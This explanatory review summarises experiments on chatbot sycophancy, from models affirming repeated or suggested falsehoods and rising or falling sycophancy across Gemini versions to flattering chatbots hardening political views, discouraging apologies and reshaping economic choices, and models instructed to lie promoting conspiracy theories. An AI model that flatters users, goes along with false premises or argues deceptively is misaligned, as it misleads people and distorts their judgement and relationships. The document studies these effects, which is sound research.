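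In a study published in *Scientific Reports*, Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested whether chatbots become more likely to affirm a false statement when a user repeats it without any new argument. They used 100 false statements, such as "A square has five sides", and repeated each one 50 times in a single conversation. Hedrih (2026) describes the results for seven models in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*. GPT-3.5, the oldest, affirmed 3 of the 100 statements at first and 18 by the fiftieth repetition. Overall, it affirmed the false statement in 12.3% of its 5,000 replies. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in 3.1% of replies and the other five models in less than 1.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, 0.08%, or four replies.

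Even these low rates may slightly overstate agreement, because the researchers also counted replies that rejected the statement but introduced another significant falsehood. Rodriguez and colleagues then tried 33 increasingly forceful prompts, from mild disagreement to insults. ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 affirmed falsehoods in 22.2% of its replies to these prompts. But many of its answers were sarcastic, and the people classifying them agreed with one another less than for any other model.

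Gentle suggestion can be much more effective than repetition at getting a chatbot to accept a falsehood. *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, from the Rochester Institute of Technology, describes an audit of five chatbots' answers about 1,000 films and 1,000 novels. Each model first produced true and false statements about a work, then tried to verify them in a separate exchange. Finally, the researchers nudged it with the false ones. As they explain in Stuff (2026), a nudge might be a fond remark about a scene that does not exist, beginning "For me, I really love the scene where". Gemini and DeepSeek accepted and repeated the falsehoods nearly half the time. ChatGPT and Grok resisted the falsehoods better, and Claude did best.

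Different model versions may explain some of the gap between these results and the Arizona ones, but the studies also used different kinds of falsehoods. A model's training text contains many statements that squares have four sides and perhaps very little about a minor scene in an old novel. Rodriguez and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect. Obscure statements made up 18% of their prompts but 23.4% of the cases in which models affirmed a statement. The user who loves an imaginary scene also isn't asking whether it exists, so a chatbot can go along with the mistake without addressing it. Someone with a mistaken belief is more likely to take it for granted like this than to repeat it fifty times.

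### Three generations of Gemini

Newer models are not reliably less sycophantic. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) compared eight versions of Google's Gemini from three generations, using 350 prompts designed to elicit sycophancy. In some, the user relied on faulty logic or falsely claimed expertise. In others, the user described unethical acts or demanded praise for their intelligence. Another language model scored each of the 8,830 replies from 1 (neutral or appropriately resistant) to 5 (enthusiastic validation of a false or harmful premise).

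When the models had no special instructions, the average sycophancy score rose from 1.90 for Gemini 2.0 to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5. Gemini 3.0 reversed the increase, but only to about the level of Gemini 2.0. Averaged over tests with and without instructions to resist false premises, its best version scored 1.42 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.43. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash, consistent with what Perez and colleagues found in 2022, but in Gemini 3.0 the larger models were slightly less sycophantic.

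Keough is an independent researcher, and his scoring has obvious weaknesses, which he discloses. The main judge was Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, which was also one of the models under test and received the lowest sycophancy score. A check with a DeepSeek model gave somewhat lower scores overall and did not show that Gemini favoured its own replies, but it covered too few replies to rule this out. The five people who checked the judge's scores were Keough, three members of his family and one other person. The rise and fall between generations is large enough to take seriously, but the tie between Gemini 2.0 and 3.0 is less certain. Because Keough wrote the prompts to provoke sycophancy, the scores do not measure how often it occurs in ordinary use.

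Scores differed more between kinds of prompt than between generations. Demands for praise scored 3.27 on average, while requests for help with something unethical scored 1.72. Keough found that whether a model refuses harmful requests, a common measure of safety, accounted for only 29% of the variation in sycophancy scores. Asking a chatbot to confirm that the user is brilliant is not a harmful request, so the chatbot has no safety reason to refuse it.

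## Does a flattering chatbot change what people believe and do?

Transcripts show how often chatbots agree with users, but not whether the conversations changed what users think. Surveying people who already use agreeable chatbots would not answer that either, because people who enjoy hearing that they are right may seek such chatbots out. Researchers therefore randomly assign participants to talk to different versions of the same model. One version has hidden instructions to side with the user, while the other may be told to argue back, stay neutral or talk about something unrelated.

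### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political topics, with 3,285 participants in total. In the first, 1,083 participants each had a short conversation with one of four versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. One version had no special instructions. Another was instructed to validate the participant's view of gun control, and a third to question that view and open the participant up to other perspectives. The fourth talked about owning cats and dogs, which provided a comparison group that had used a chatbot but not discussed guns. All participants stated their view on gun control, and how certain they were of it, before and after the conversation.

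Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the flattering chatbot raised attitude extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. The disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the conversation about pets, and Rathje and colleagues report that disagreeable chatbots also reduced certainty. These effects are small; on a 100-point scale, the flattering chatbot would have moved someone from 80 to 83 at most.

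The flattered and the challenged participants therefore ended about five points apart, but flattery accounts for only a little over half of that distance.

The researchers had expected GPT-4o without instructions to make views more extreme too, but it had no significant effect. With about 270 people in each group, the experiment might have missed an effect half as large as that of deliberate flattery, so the default chatbot may still have had some effect.

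In the second experiment, 1,019 people talked with GPT-5 about abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people and three models (GPT-5, Claude and Gemini), tested which part of flattery causes its effects. A chatbot that takes someone's side on immigration can tell them their view is sensible and can also give them facts that support it. Rathje and colleagues made one flattering chatbot that supplied such facts and another that only validated the person's view, and they split the disagreeable chatbot in the same way.

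People who had talked to the flattering chatbot ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who had talked to the disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots supplied facts. Validation affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

This fits Guess and Coppock's experiment on gun control, in which people's views moved in the direction of the evidence they read. A flattering chatbot selects evidence that supports the user's existing view, though every fact it gives may be true. If the result holds, removing the compliments without changing the choice of facts would make a chatbot less enjoyable, but it would harden opinions just as much. However, the groups in the chatbot experiment averaged fewer than 300 people, so validation alone may have an effect too small for the experiment to detect.

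Rathje and colleagues also found that flattering chatbots made participants more likely to consider themselves better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy, even though the conversations had been about politics.

### Quarrels with other people

Cheng and colleagues studied how flattery affects people in a dispute with a friend, relative or housemate. In two of their three experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four situations from r/AmITheAsshole. In each situation, Reddit's readers had blamed the person who posted it, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read a reply that either affirmed or condemned their behaviour in the situation, then wrote a message to the other person. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour.

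In the third experiment, participants recalled a dispute from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model was instructed to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as none of these.

The table gives the average rating after the flattering version minus the average after the critical one.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
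|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live conversation about a real dispute | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own quarrels, perhaps because they knew far more about them than the chatbot did, but a full point out of seven is still a lot for one conversation.

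Among participants who had received criticism, 75% of the letters they wrote to the other person apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% among those who had received flattery. These letters are the closest evidence on behaviour, since nobody observed whether participants later apologised. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference, but Cheng and colleagues did not test this by adding that point of view to a flattering reply.

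Two possible safeguards, a machine-like tone and an AI label, did not noticeably reduce the effects of flattery. In the first experiment, participants got the same content in either a warm, human-sounding style or a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. In the second, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had, although AI had written all the replies. People trusted the reply less and thought its advice was worse when they were told it came from AI, but its flattery affected them about as much. Labeling flattering advice as AI-written would probably not protect people from agreeing with it.

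The effects also held across age, gender, personality and attitudes to AI, so they were not confined to a few suggestible people.

However, all of these differences are between flattery and criticism, and no group went without a chatbot. In the live experiment, participants rated how right they had been at roughly 5.2 on average after flattery and 4.2 after criticism, but people who thought the quarrel over alone might have given either rating. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version for comparison, and explain that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval. This suggests that a chatbot can affirm someone just by not objecting.

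A later experiment, which shared two researchers with the earlier study, did include a neutral chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either a flattering or a neutral version. After one conversation, the flattered participants did not blame the other person more, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective. Blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right, so both results can be true. But the new result makes it more likely that criticism produced a good part of the earlier differences.

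It also matters whether the participants were at fault. In the imagined disputes, a crowd of readers had already decided that they were, so the critical reply was arguably the better advice. Nobody had judged the real disputes. The critical chatbot faulted everyone who talked to it, and some of those people had presumably done nothing wrong. For them, losing confidence was a mistake, and apologizing might also have been a mistake.

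### Three weeks of personal advice

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 American adults to test whether the effects of one conversation wear off by the next day or build up as people return for more. It was the longest of the five studies in their paper, which included 3,075 people in all. They assigned participants to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations about personal matters, choosing from sixteen topics in which they had done, or were considering, something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose these topics because agreement is most likely to be harmful there.

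All three chatbots were versions of GPT-4o. The model still flattered users when it wasn't told to, so the researchers made the neutral version by running its replies through a second step that removed praise and validation.

At the start, people generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family. The preference for people over the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale among those with the flattering chatbot than among those with the neutral one. The flattering chatbot's users were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). That difference is 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 42nd percentile.

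Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the flattering chatbot made other people seem less understanding by comparison. Participants with the neutral chatbot felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. With the flattering chatbot, the difference was only 0.13 points. This smaller difference statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers controlled which chatbot people used, not how understood they felt, so something else about the conversations could have caused both changes.

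These effects mostly did not grow over the three weeks. The shift in where people would go for advice appeared early and persisted. Of the measures participants filled in after each conversation, only the feeling of being understood by the chatbot kept rising. It also rose with the neutral chatbot, but less steeply. This happened even though the software erased the history after every conversation.

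Participants with the flattering chatbot and those with the neutral one spent similar amounts of time with other people and felt similarly well understood by them. The flattered participants were also no less willing than the neutral group to accept that they might be mistaken, which psychologists call intellectual humility. They felt surer of their views than participants with the challenging chatbot, but not significantly surer than those with the neutral one.

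They also did not rate themselves more favourably against the average person, although Rathje and colleagues had found that people did so after brief political conversations. They tended slightly to rate themselves above particular people in their lives, but this could easily be chance. The boost to self-image may fade by the time of a final survey, or it may depend on what the researchers compare flattery with. Neither experiment can distinguish between these explanations.

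The group without a chatbot filled in only the first and last surveys, but the researchers measured advice-seeking and social satisfaction every week. For those two results, they could therefore compare the flattering chatbot only with a neutral one. People with no chatbot might have been more or less satisfied with their friends than either chatbot group.

A smaller study in the same paper measured the immediate effects of a single conversation. Its 592 participants described a personal problem, named someone they would normally take it to, and then discussed it with a flattering or neutral chatbot. Those who used the flattering chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (by 0.26). If they acted on that feeling, they would miss any objections that person might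 have raised.

A chatbot that reinforces people's opinions may make them more agreeable when they later talk to others. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song and colleagues, 2026), participants talked to a chatbot that reinforced their opinion, opposed it or took a balanced position, and then had a discussion with other people. Those who had talked to the reinforcing chatbot used agreeable expressions 49% of the time in that discussion, compared with 39% after the balanced chatbot and 31% after the opposing one. The frequency of disagreeable expressions hardly differed. Participants may have carried over the tone of the chatbot conversation. This politeness could help a discussion along, or it could mean that people were less ready to question one another.

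### What people thought of the flattering chatbot

People usually preferred flattery to the alternatives researchers offered. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality than critical ones and said they were 13% more likely to return with similar questions. They also trusted the flattering model's competence and integrity more. Such ratings matter outside the laboratory because developers train chatbots on people's preferences.

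Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try their three chatbots, without labels, and pick the one they would most like to keep talking to. The flattering one received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it had understood them best. They were no more likely than the others to say it had given the most useful advice, and people who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to call its advice objective. Each trial lasted only three turns, which is hardly long enough to find out whether a chatbot's advice works.

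People may want a friendly adviser but still be put off by a fawning one. When Conlon and Schwardmann made an ordinary chatbot more sycophantic, participants found it less useful and enjoyed it less. The ordinary chatbot already tended to side with the user, and was neither critical nor cold.

Whether users notice flattery depends on what researchers ask them. Rathje and colleagues' participants considered the flattering chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. Similarly, the Stanford students in 1979 found fault with the death penalty study that contradicted their views. In the experiments on personal disputes, by contrast, people were equally likely to call either kind of AI objective, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026). Stanford concludes that users could not tell when an AI was being too agreeable.

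People can recognise flattery when a questionnaire draws their attention to it. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people who were asked directly about sycophancy rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations above less sycophantic ones, a very large difference. But people don't seem to conclude that a flattering chatbot is giving them a slanted account of the facts.

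A chatbot's flattery can be easy to miss because of its wording. Stanford describes a model's answer to a user who had spent two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed. The reply began "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" and went on to speak of understanding the relationship beyond money, but never said that the user was right. In research by Sun and Wang, described in the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, people often recognised excessive praise, but many found an AI more authentic when it quietly shifted its position toward theirs in a neutral tone. Their attitudes to self-driving cars, the topic they discussed, stayed much the same.

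Trust may make flattery more effective. In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, the effects of flattery and criticism differed more among people who considered the adviser objective. But the researchers did not control who held that opinion, so the result doesn't show that trust caused the larger difference. Someone who believes they behaved well will probably also consider a reply that says so objective.

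### How closely the flattering versions resembled real products

A chatbot instructed to agree can agree more than any commercial chatbot does, so effects found in these experiments may not occur in ordinary use. For personal disputes, however, Cheng and colleagues found that their flattering model endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. It was their critical model that differed from commercial chatbots. Their live experiment is therefore a fairly good guide to what would happen if a company made its chatbot much harsher about users' conduct.

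The neutral chatbot in the three-week experiment was also unusual, because the researchers had to remove validation that GPT-4o produced by default. People who switched from an ordinary chatbot to the flattering one would therefore probably notice a smaller difference than people who switched from the neutral one.

The results differ for politics, where chatbots told to flatter users made their views more extreme, but GPT-4o without instructions had no significant effect. A likely reason is that models without instructions tend to give both sides' arguments on disputes such as gun control, even when they are reluctant to tell someone that they have treated a friend badly. If one-sided facts harden opinions, a chatbot that also gives the other side's facts should do less damage than one told to omit them.

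## Does ordinary chatbot advice leave people more extreme than no advice?

Most people who ask a chatbot for advice use one that nobody has told to flatter or criticise them, and many would otherwise decide for themselves. Conlon and Schwardmann compared these two situations. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each of them ten decisions, drawn at random from a set of thirty that other economists had used in earlier research. Using an existing set kept them from picking tasks likely to produce a particular result.

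Participants split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, decided how many tedious counting jobs to do for 25 cents each, and chose how much to put into a shared pot with two strangers. In 24 of the 30 tasks, their decision could affect their pay. After reading about each decision, they said which of two directions they were leaning in. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide straight away, to talk to a default chatbot first, or to talk to a more sycophantic one first. The two chatbots differed only in that the sycophantic one had an added instruction to help users "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Everyone did at least three tasks under each condition. The conversations lasted about three minutes. Half used GPT-4o and half used GPT-5.2.

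### Slanted advice and milder choices

To measure how slanted the advice was, Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations that might affect the decisions, such as the risk of losing money in a bad year for stocks. A language model then marked which ones the chatbot raised in each conversation. Human assistants who read a sample of 160 conversations agreed with the model's markings 79% of the time and with one another 73% of the time.

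The default chatbot made 63% more points for the user's initial leaning than against it. It significantly favoured the user's side in 23 of the 30 tasks and the opposite side in one.

Choices nevertheless converged. Among people who decided without AI, those leaning up chose 1.03 standard deviations higher on average than those leaning down. Talking to the default chatbot lowered the choices of people leaning up by 0.113 and raised the choices of people leaning down by 0.103, so the gap changed by

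−0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216

or about a fifth of its original size. The estimate pointed toward convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks. The only task with even weak evidence of divergence asked how much people would pay for two bags of coffee.

The table shows how each chatbot changed the results compared with deciding alone. Apart from the first row, the figures are in standard deviations.

| | Default chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
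|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's points that supported the user | 62% | 77% |
| Choices of people leaning up | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Choices of people leaning down | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Gap in choices | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Gap in confidence | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Errors on tasks with a right answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |

One conversation in the paper shows how a sympathetic chatbot can still moderate a choice. A participant with $3 was leaning toward putting little into the shared pot. The default chatbot said that holding back was tempting and calculated that each dollar contributed would return only 40 cents to the participant. But it also suggested contributing 40–50% as a middle course, and the participant put in $1.61. Another participant who was also leaning toward giving little told the more sycophantic chatbot that people had been ungenerous in the past. The chatbot called this experience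 "a valuable guide", and the participant contributed nothing. These are only two conversations, chosen as illustrations, but they match the averages.

The figure of 0.22 probably overstates the convergence. Three of the tasks had only two options, such as cooperating with a partner or not. Most people already choose the option they lean toward, so anything that makes their choices more erratic will move some of them to the other, which looks like convergence. When Conlon and Schwardmann used people's certainty about which option was better instead of their choices in these tasks, the overall effect fell to 0.13 standard deviations, which is still clearly different from zero.

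Few researchers expected this result. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 84.7% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic. If it was, 82.3% expected divergence. Only 10.0% expected convergence at least as large as the 0.13 the experiment found.

The survey drew the experts' attention to sycophancy before asking for this forecast, which may have made them more pessimistic. Even so, their answers help answer the objection that the experiment's tasks were too harmless for flattery to matter, because the experts had read descriptions of all thirty tasks and still expected the chatbot to drive people apart.

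### Accuracy and confidence

Seven of the tasks had a right answer, so Conlon and Schwardmann could check whether the chatbot had helped. On those tasks, people who talked to the default chatbot made errors that were 0.12 standard deviations smaller. The other 23 tasks had no right answer, so the milder choices people made on them were not necessarily wiser.

The gain in accuracy suggests that people learned something from the advice. Choices converged more when the chatbot stated more checkable facts and, on tasks with a right answer, when it mentioned a number close to that answer. They did not converge more when conversations were longer or when the chatbot asked more questions, so extra time to think is a less likely explanation. However, participants' messages influenced these conversations, and people who drew more facts out of the chatbot may have been more open to changing their minds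 anyway. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that users expect some flattery and discount it.

The added instruction to build up the user's confidence almost eliminated the convergence, leaving the gap in choices about the same as among people who had decided alone. Sycophancy therefore left people further apart than ordinary advice did, but not further apart than no advice. With the added instruction, choices still converged slightly after conversations with GPT-4o, but not with GPT-5.2.

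The more sycophantic chatbot did polarise participants' confidence. Participants rated how certain they were that the best choice lay above or below a fixed point, such as half of the money they could give away. People who initially leaned high and people who initially leaned low ended up 0.12 standard deviations further apart on this measure after talking to this chatbot than after deciding alone. Their choices were much the same as they would have been without it, but they became surer that they had started on the correct side.

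On tasks with a right answer, the same chatbot raised people's certainty in their answers about as much as the default chatbot did, but it improved their accuracy less reliably. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and between tasks, its improvement in accuracy fell to 0.04 standard deviations and was no longer significant, while the default chatbot's stayed at 0.12.

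### Would commercial chatbots have the same effect?

To check whether the experiment's default chatbot was milder than the ones people use, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the experiment's 60 standard opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 102 other models from 17 companies. These included the models behind the leading consumer products in September 2026. All 102 gave more support than opposition on average, but 73.5% were less slanted than the experiment's default chatbot, and none was as slanted as its more sycophantic chatbot. Models released since 2024 showed no trend toward more sycophancy.

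This comparison covered only the first reply to each message, so it did not test what happens when a user keeps pressing the chatbot. About a quarter of the replies contained no arguments that the rating model recognised for either side, and the researchers counted those as balanced. Individual products can also change between versions, as Keough found with Gemini.

In this experiment, participants did not show a preference for flattery that might lead companies to make their chatbots more sycophantic. On five-point scales, they rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the default one, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again. These differences are tiny. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 had a larger effect, raising rated usefulness by 0.18 points and the share of participants who wanted to use the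 same chatbot again by 5.6 percentage points.

Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment were mostly trying to make good decisions about money, and their preference may not extend to personal problems. For those, Ibrahim and colleagues found that more than half of people picked a flattering chatbot over a neutral one and a challenging one.

The default chatbot reduced the gap in choices by about 0.20 standard deviations whether or not participants had wanted to discuss the task. This matters because the average effect could also be misleading if people sought advice mainly where it did the most harm. Before each decision, participants said whether they would prefer to discuss it or a later one with a chatbot. They were keener to discuss complex problems and ones with a right answer, and less keen to discuss moral ones.

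Frequent users of AI were not more vulnerable either. The default chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly, and by 0.10 among those who used it less. Perhaps experience teaches people to allow for flattery, but the researchers did not assign how often people used AI, so the difference may have another cause. Frequent users also found the conversations more useful, so they may have paid more attention to the advice.

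In an earlier version of the paper, Conlon and Schwardmann wrote that AI advice "depolarizes choices". In the October 2026 revision, they write of convergence instead, which is the better word because hardly any of the tasks were political. The tasks were also short, and most involved small sums of money. Few participants are likely to have had strong feelings about how many counting jobs to take on, and nobody discussed the same worry with the same chatbot over several weeks.

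### Conversations about public policy

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether talking to a chatbot about political questions changes opinions in the way that careful public discussion does. It used a different standard of comparison, the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree. Then they survey the same people again.

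Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four such polls held in the United States between 2019 and 2023. The proposals concerned taxes and benefits, voting rules, climate and energy, and how chatbots should behave. The researchers asked 4,088 Americans to rate proposals on one topic each, from 0 to 10. About three-quarters then discussed that topic with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The rest talked to a chatbot about travel. The models had only minimal instructions to act as discussion partners, and the policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

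Talking to a chatbot about a proposal tended to move average support in the same direction as deliberation had. Conversations about travel produced no such pattern, so what the chatbots said about the policies must have affected opinions. The choice of model made little difference to people's opinions, even though they rated some models as much more enjoyable and compelling than others.

But unlike deliberation, chatbot conversations did not bring people's opinions closer together. In the deliberative polls, the standard deviation of opinions on a proposal fell by 0.13 points on average. After the chatbot conversations, it rose by 0.11 points on questions about national policy and 0.10 on those about AI. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but was practically unchanged (+0.03) after the chatbot conversations.

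Hewitt and colleagues found a statistically significant rise in the spread of opinions after the conversation, but the rise was not significantly larger than the change in the travel group (p = 0.07). If discussing policy made no difference, a result at least this strong would still occur about 7 times in 100. Some of the rise may have come from answering the same questions twice. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the chatbots made opinions more spread out, though there was no sign of the narrowing that deliberation produced.

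Opinions can also spread out without anyone's initial leaning becoming stronger. Suppose ten people know nothing about a voting reform and all rate it 5. After discussing it with a chatbot, five rate it 4 and five rate it 6. The standard deviation has risen from 0 to 1, but nobody had an existing view that could become more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann avoided this ambiguity by recording which way people leaned and then comparing the two groups. In Hewitt and colleagues' study, the gap between the parties did not change, which suggests that the chatbots did not push Democrats and Republicans apart, but people within each party may have moved in different directions.

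Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that chatbots may flatter users more than political opponents do, and so lose some of the benefit of deliberation. Another possible reason is that people in a deliberative poll read the same briefing and hear one another's objections, while each chatbot user has a private conversation guided by their own questions. Even a chatbot that never flattered users might tell one person mostly about a policy's cost and another mostly about its benefits.

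### Chatbots told to argue against a belief

Researchers can also instruct a chatbot to challenge what someone believes. This tests whether a conversation with AI can weaken a strong conviction, though it differs from ordinary advice. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had persuaded them. A language model condensed each description into a statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory, responding to the person's own evidence, while a comparison group talked to it about something unrelated.

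The conversations reduced belief in the conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the effect remained two months later. Belief in unrelated conspiracy theories fell too.

*Science*, which published the paper, issued an expression of concern about it in 2026. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their rules for excluding participants inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The corrected data, which Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026, cover 2,044 believers and still show a reduction of about 20%. Brendan Nyhan, who also worked on the Facebook experiment with like-minded sources, told Retraction Watch in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

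The original researchers, Costello, Pennycook and Rand, have since repeated it in two further experiments with 2,193 people (*Just the Facts*, 2026). In the first, average confidence fell from 80.5 to 69.6. In the second, which used GPT-5.2, it fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points among people who had talked about an unrelated topic. Of those who began the second experiment on the "true" side of the scale, 23.1% ended on the "false" side, so most believers became less sure without giving up the theory.

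The new experiments mainly tested which part of the conversation mattered. The researchers told some people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the exchange to others as a debate. They also tried replies of half the usual length and, in the second experiment, a single message instead of a conversation. None of these changes clearly weakened the effect, and the single message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a conversation.

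Only the version instructed to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument did much worse. It reduced belief by 3.8 points instead of 10.9, although the model still told people that the theory was false. The first experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points, so it may have missed smaller effects of tone and framing.

Other groups of believers responded similarly. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election. A chatbot that checked their claims made them less confident in this belief, and appealing to their values worked no better than giving them information. *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the effect does not depend on participants knowing they are talking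 to an AI. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that such conversations also work against emerging conspiracy theories.

A chatbot can strengthen false beliefs by the same means. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had models argue for or against it. Models allowed to lie substantially shifted belief in whichever direction they argued. Participants rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative.

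Chatbots were much less effective at promoting conspiracies when instructed to give only accurate information, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. These results are reassuring about models with such limits, but a chatbot required to be accurate could still choose only the true facts that suit a user.

### Why the flattery experiments found more harm

The choice of comparison group explains part of the disagreement. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the gap in choices was 0.18 standard deviations wider after the more sycophantic chatbot than after the default one, but that wider gap was about the same as in the group without AI. If the researchers had tested only the two chatbots, they would have reported that sycophancy pushes people's choices further apart. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels had no group without AI.

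This cannot explain why, in Rathje and colleagues' experiment on gun control, deliberate flattery made attitudes more extreme even when compared with a conversation about pets. Rathje's chatbot may have had stronger instructions, since 23% of the points made by Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot were still opposing arguments. The topics also differed. People who already have an opinion on gun control may be more receptive to supporting arguments than people deciding how to split $3 with a stranger.

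Neither Rathje and colleagues' experiment nor DeliberationBench found that default chatbots hardened political views. But neither found that the chatbots brought people closer together, so the convergence in economic decisions may not extend to politics.

The evidence on moral questions is also uncertain. In the stricter analysis that allowed for two-option tasks, the default chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.07 standard deviations on tasks with a moral or social side and by 0.16 on the others. Both the 0.07 and the difference between the two figures could be due to chance. Even the moral and social tasks, which ranged from sharing money with a stranger to putting a price on a carbon offset, have little in common with a fight between old friends.

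The studies seem to conflict partly because they measured different things. Rathje and colleagues asked about attitudes and certainty, Cheng and colleagues asked people how right they had been, and Conlon and Schwardmann mainly observed choices. When Conlon and Schwardmann also measured confidence, their more sycophantic chatbot pushed people further toward their initial leaning, much as flattery had in the political experiment. Becoming surer of a decision may not change a person's immediate choice but may make them harder to persuade later. None of these experiments followed people long enough to find out.

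Beliefs that matter to people can change if a chatbot gives them good evidence against those beliefs. In the second conspiracy experiment in *Just the Facts*, belief fell by 9.8 points more than in the comparison group among people who called the theory very important to their view of the world, and by 14.7 points more among everyone else. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and even the smaller effect is large. The conspiracy experiments therefore count against the idea that AI simply moderates practical decisions and hardens beliefs that are part of someone's identity.

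The facts a chatbot supplies seem to matter more than its tone. Rathje and colleagues found that flattery hardened political views only when it came with supporting facts, and the conspiracy conversations lost most of their effect when the chatbot gave no evidence. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, choices converged more when the chatbot stated more facts. A default chatbot can take the user's side and still tell them something they had overlooked, such as how little of each dollar in a shared pot comes back to them.

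In a personal quarrel, a chatbot usually has no comparable information to offer. It can calculate a tax bill or look up how often stocks lose money, but it knows only what one of the two people has said about the argument. It could still ask how the other person saw things, though the flattering chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' experiments was less likely to mention the other person's view. Convergence is therefore least certain when the chatbot depends most on the user's account.

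## Do systems trained on human judgements return our errors magnified?

An AI system can strengthen a bias even in someone who has given no hint of an opinion, because the human answers it learned from may contain common errors. If the system makes such an error more consistently than people do, this is called bias amplification, and people who then work with the system may pick up the larger error.

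Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, built this loop in a laboratory, in experiments with 1,401 people in total. They started with a task that has a right answer. Fifty people looked at sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Everyone judged 100 sets, exactly half of which were more sad. The researchers counted "more sad" as 1 and "more happy" as 0, and calculated

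bias = (1/n) Σ Cᵢ − 0.5

where Cᵢ is the answer to set i and n is the number of answers. Someone who called 70% of the sets sad would have a bias of 0.2, or 20 percentage points. The participants called 53% of them sad, a bias of 3 points. Most of this came from the first quarter of the task, and it shrank with practice.

Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets, half of which were again sad. The network classified 65% of the new sets as sad. The same kind of network was 96% accurate when trained on the correct answers, so the task was not too hard for it.

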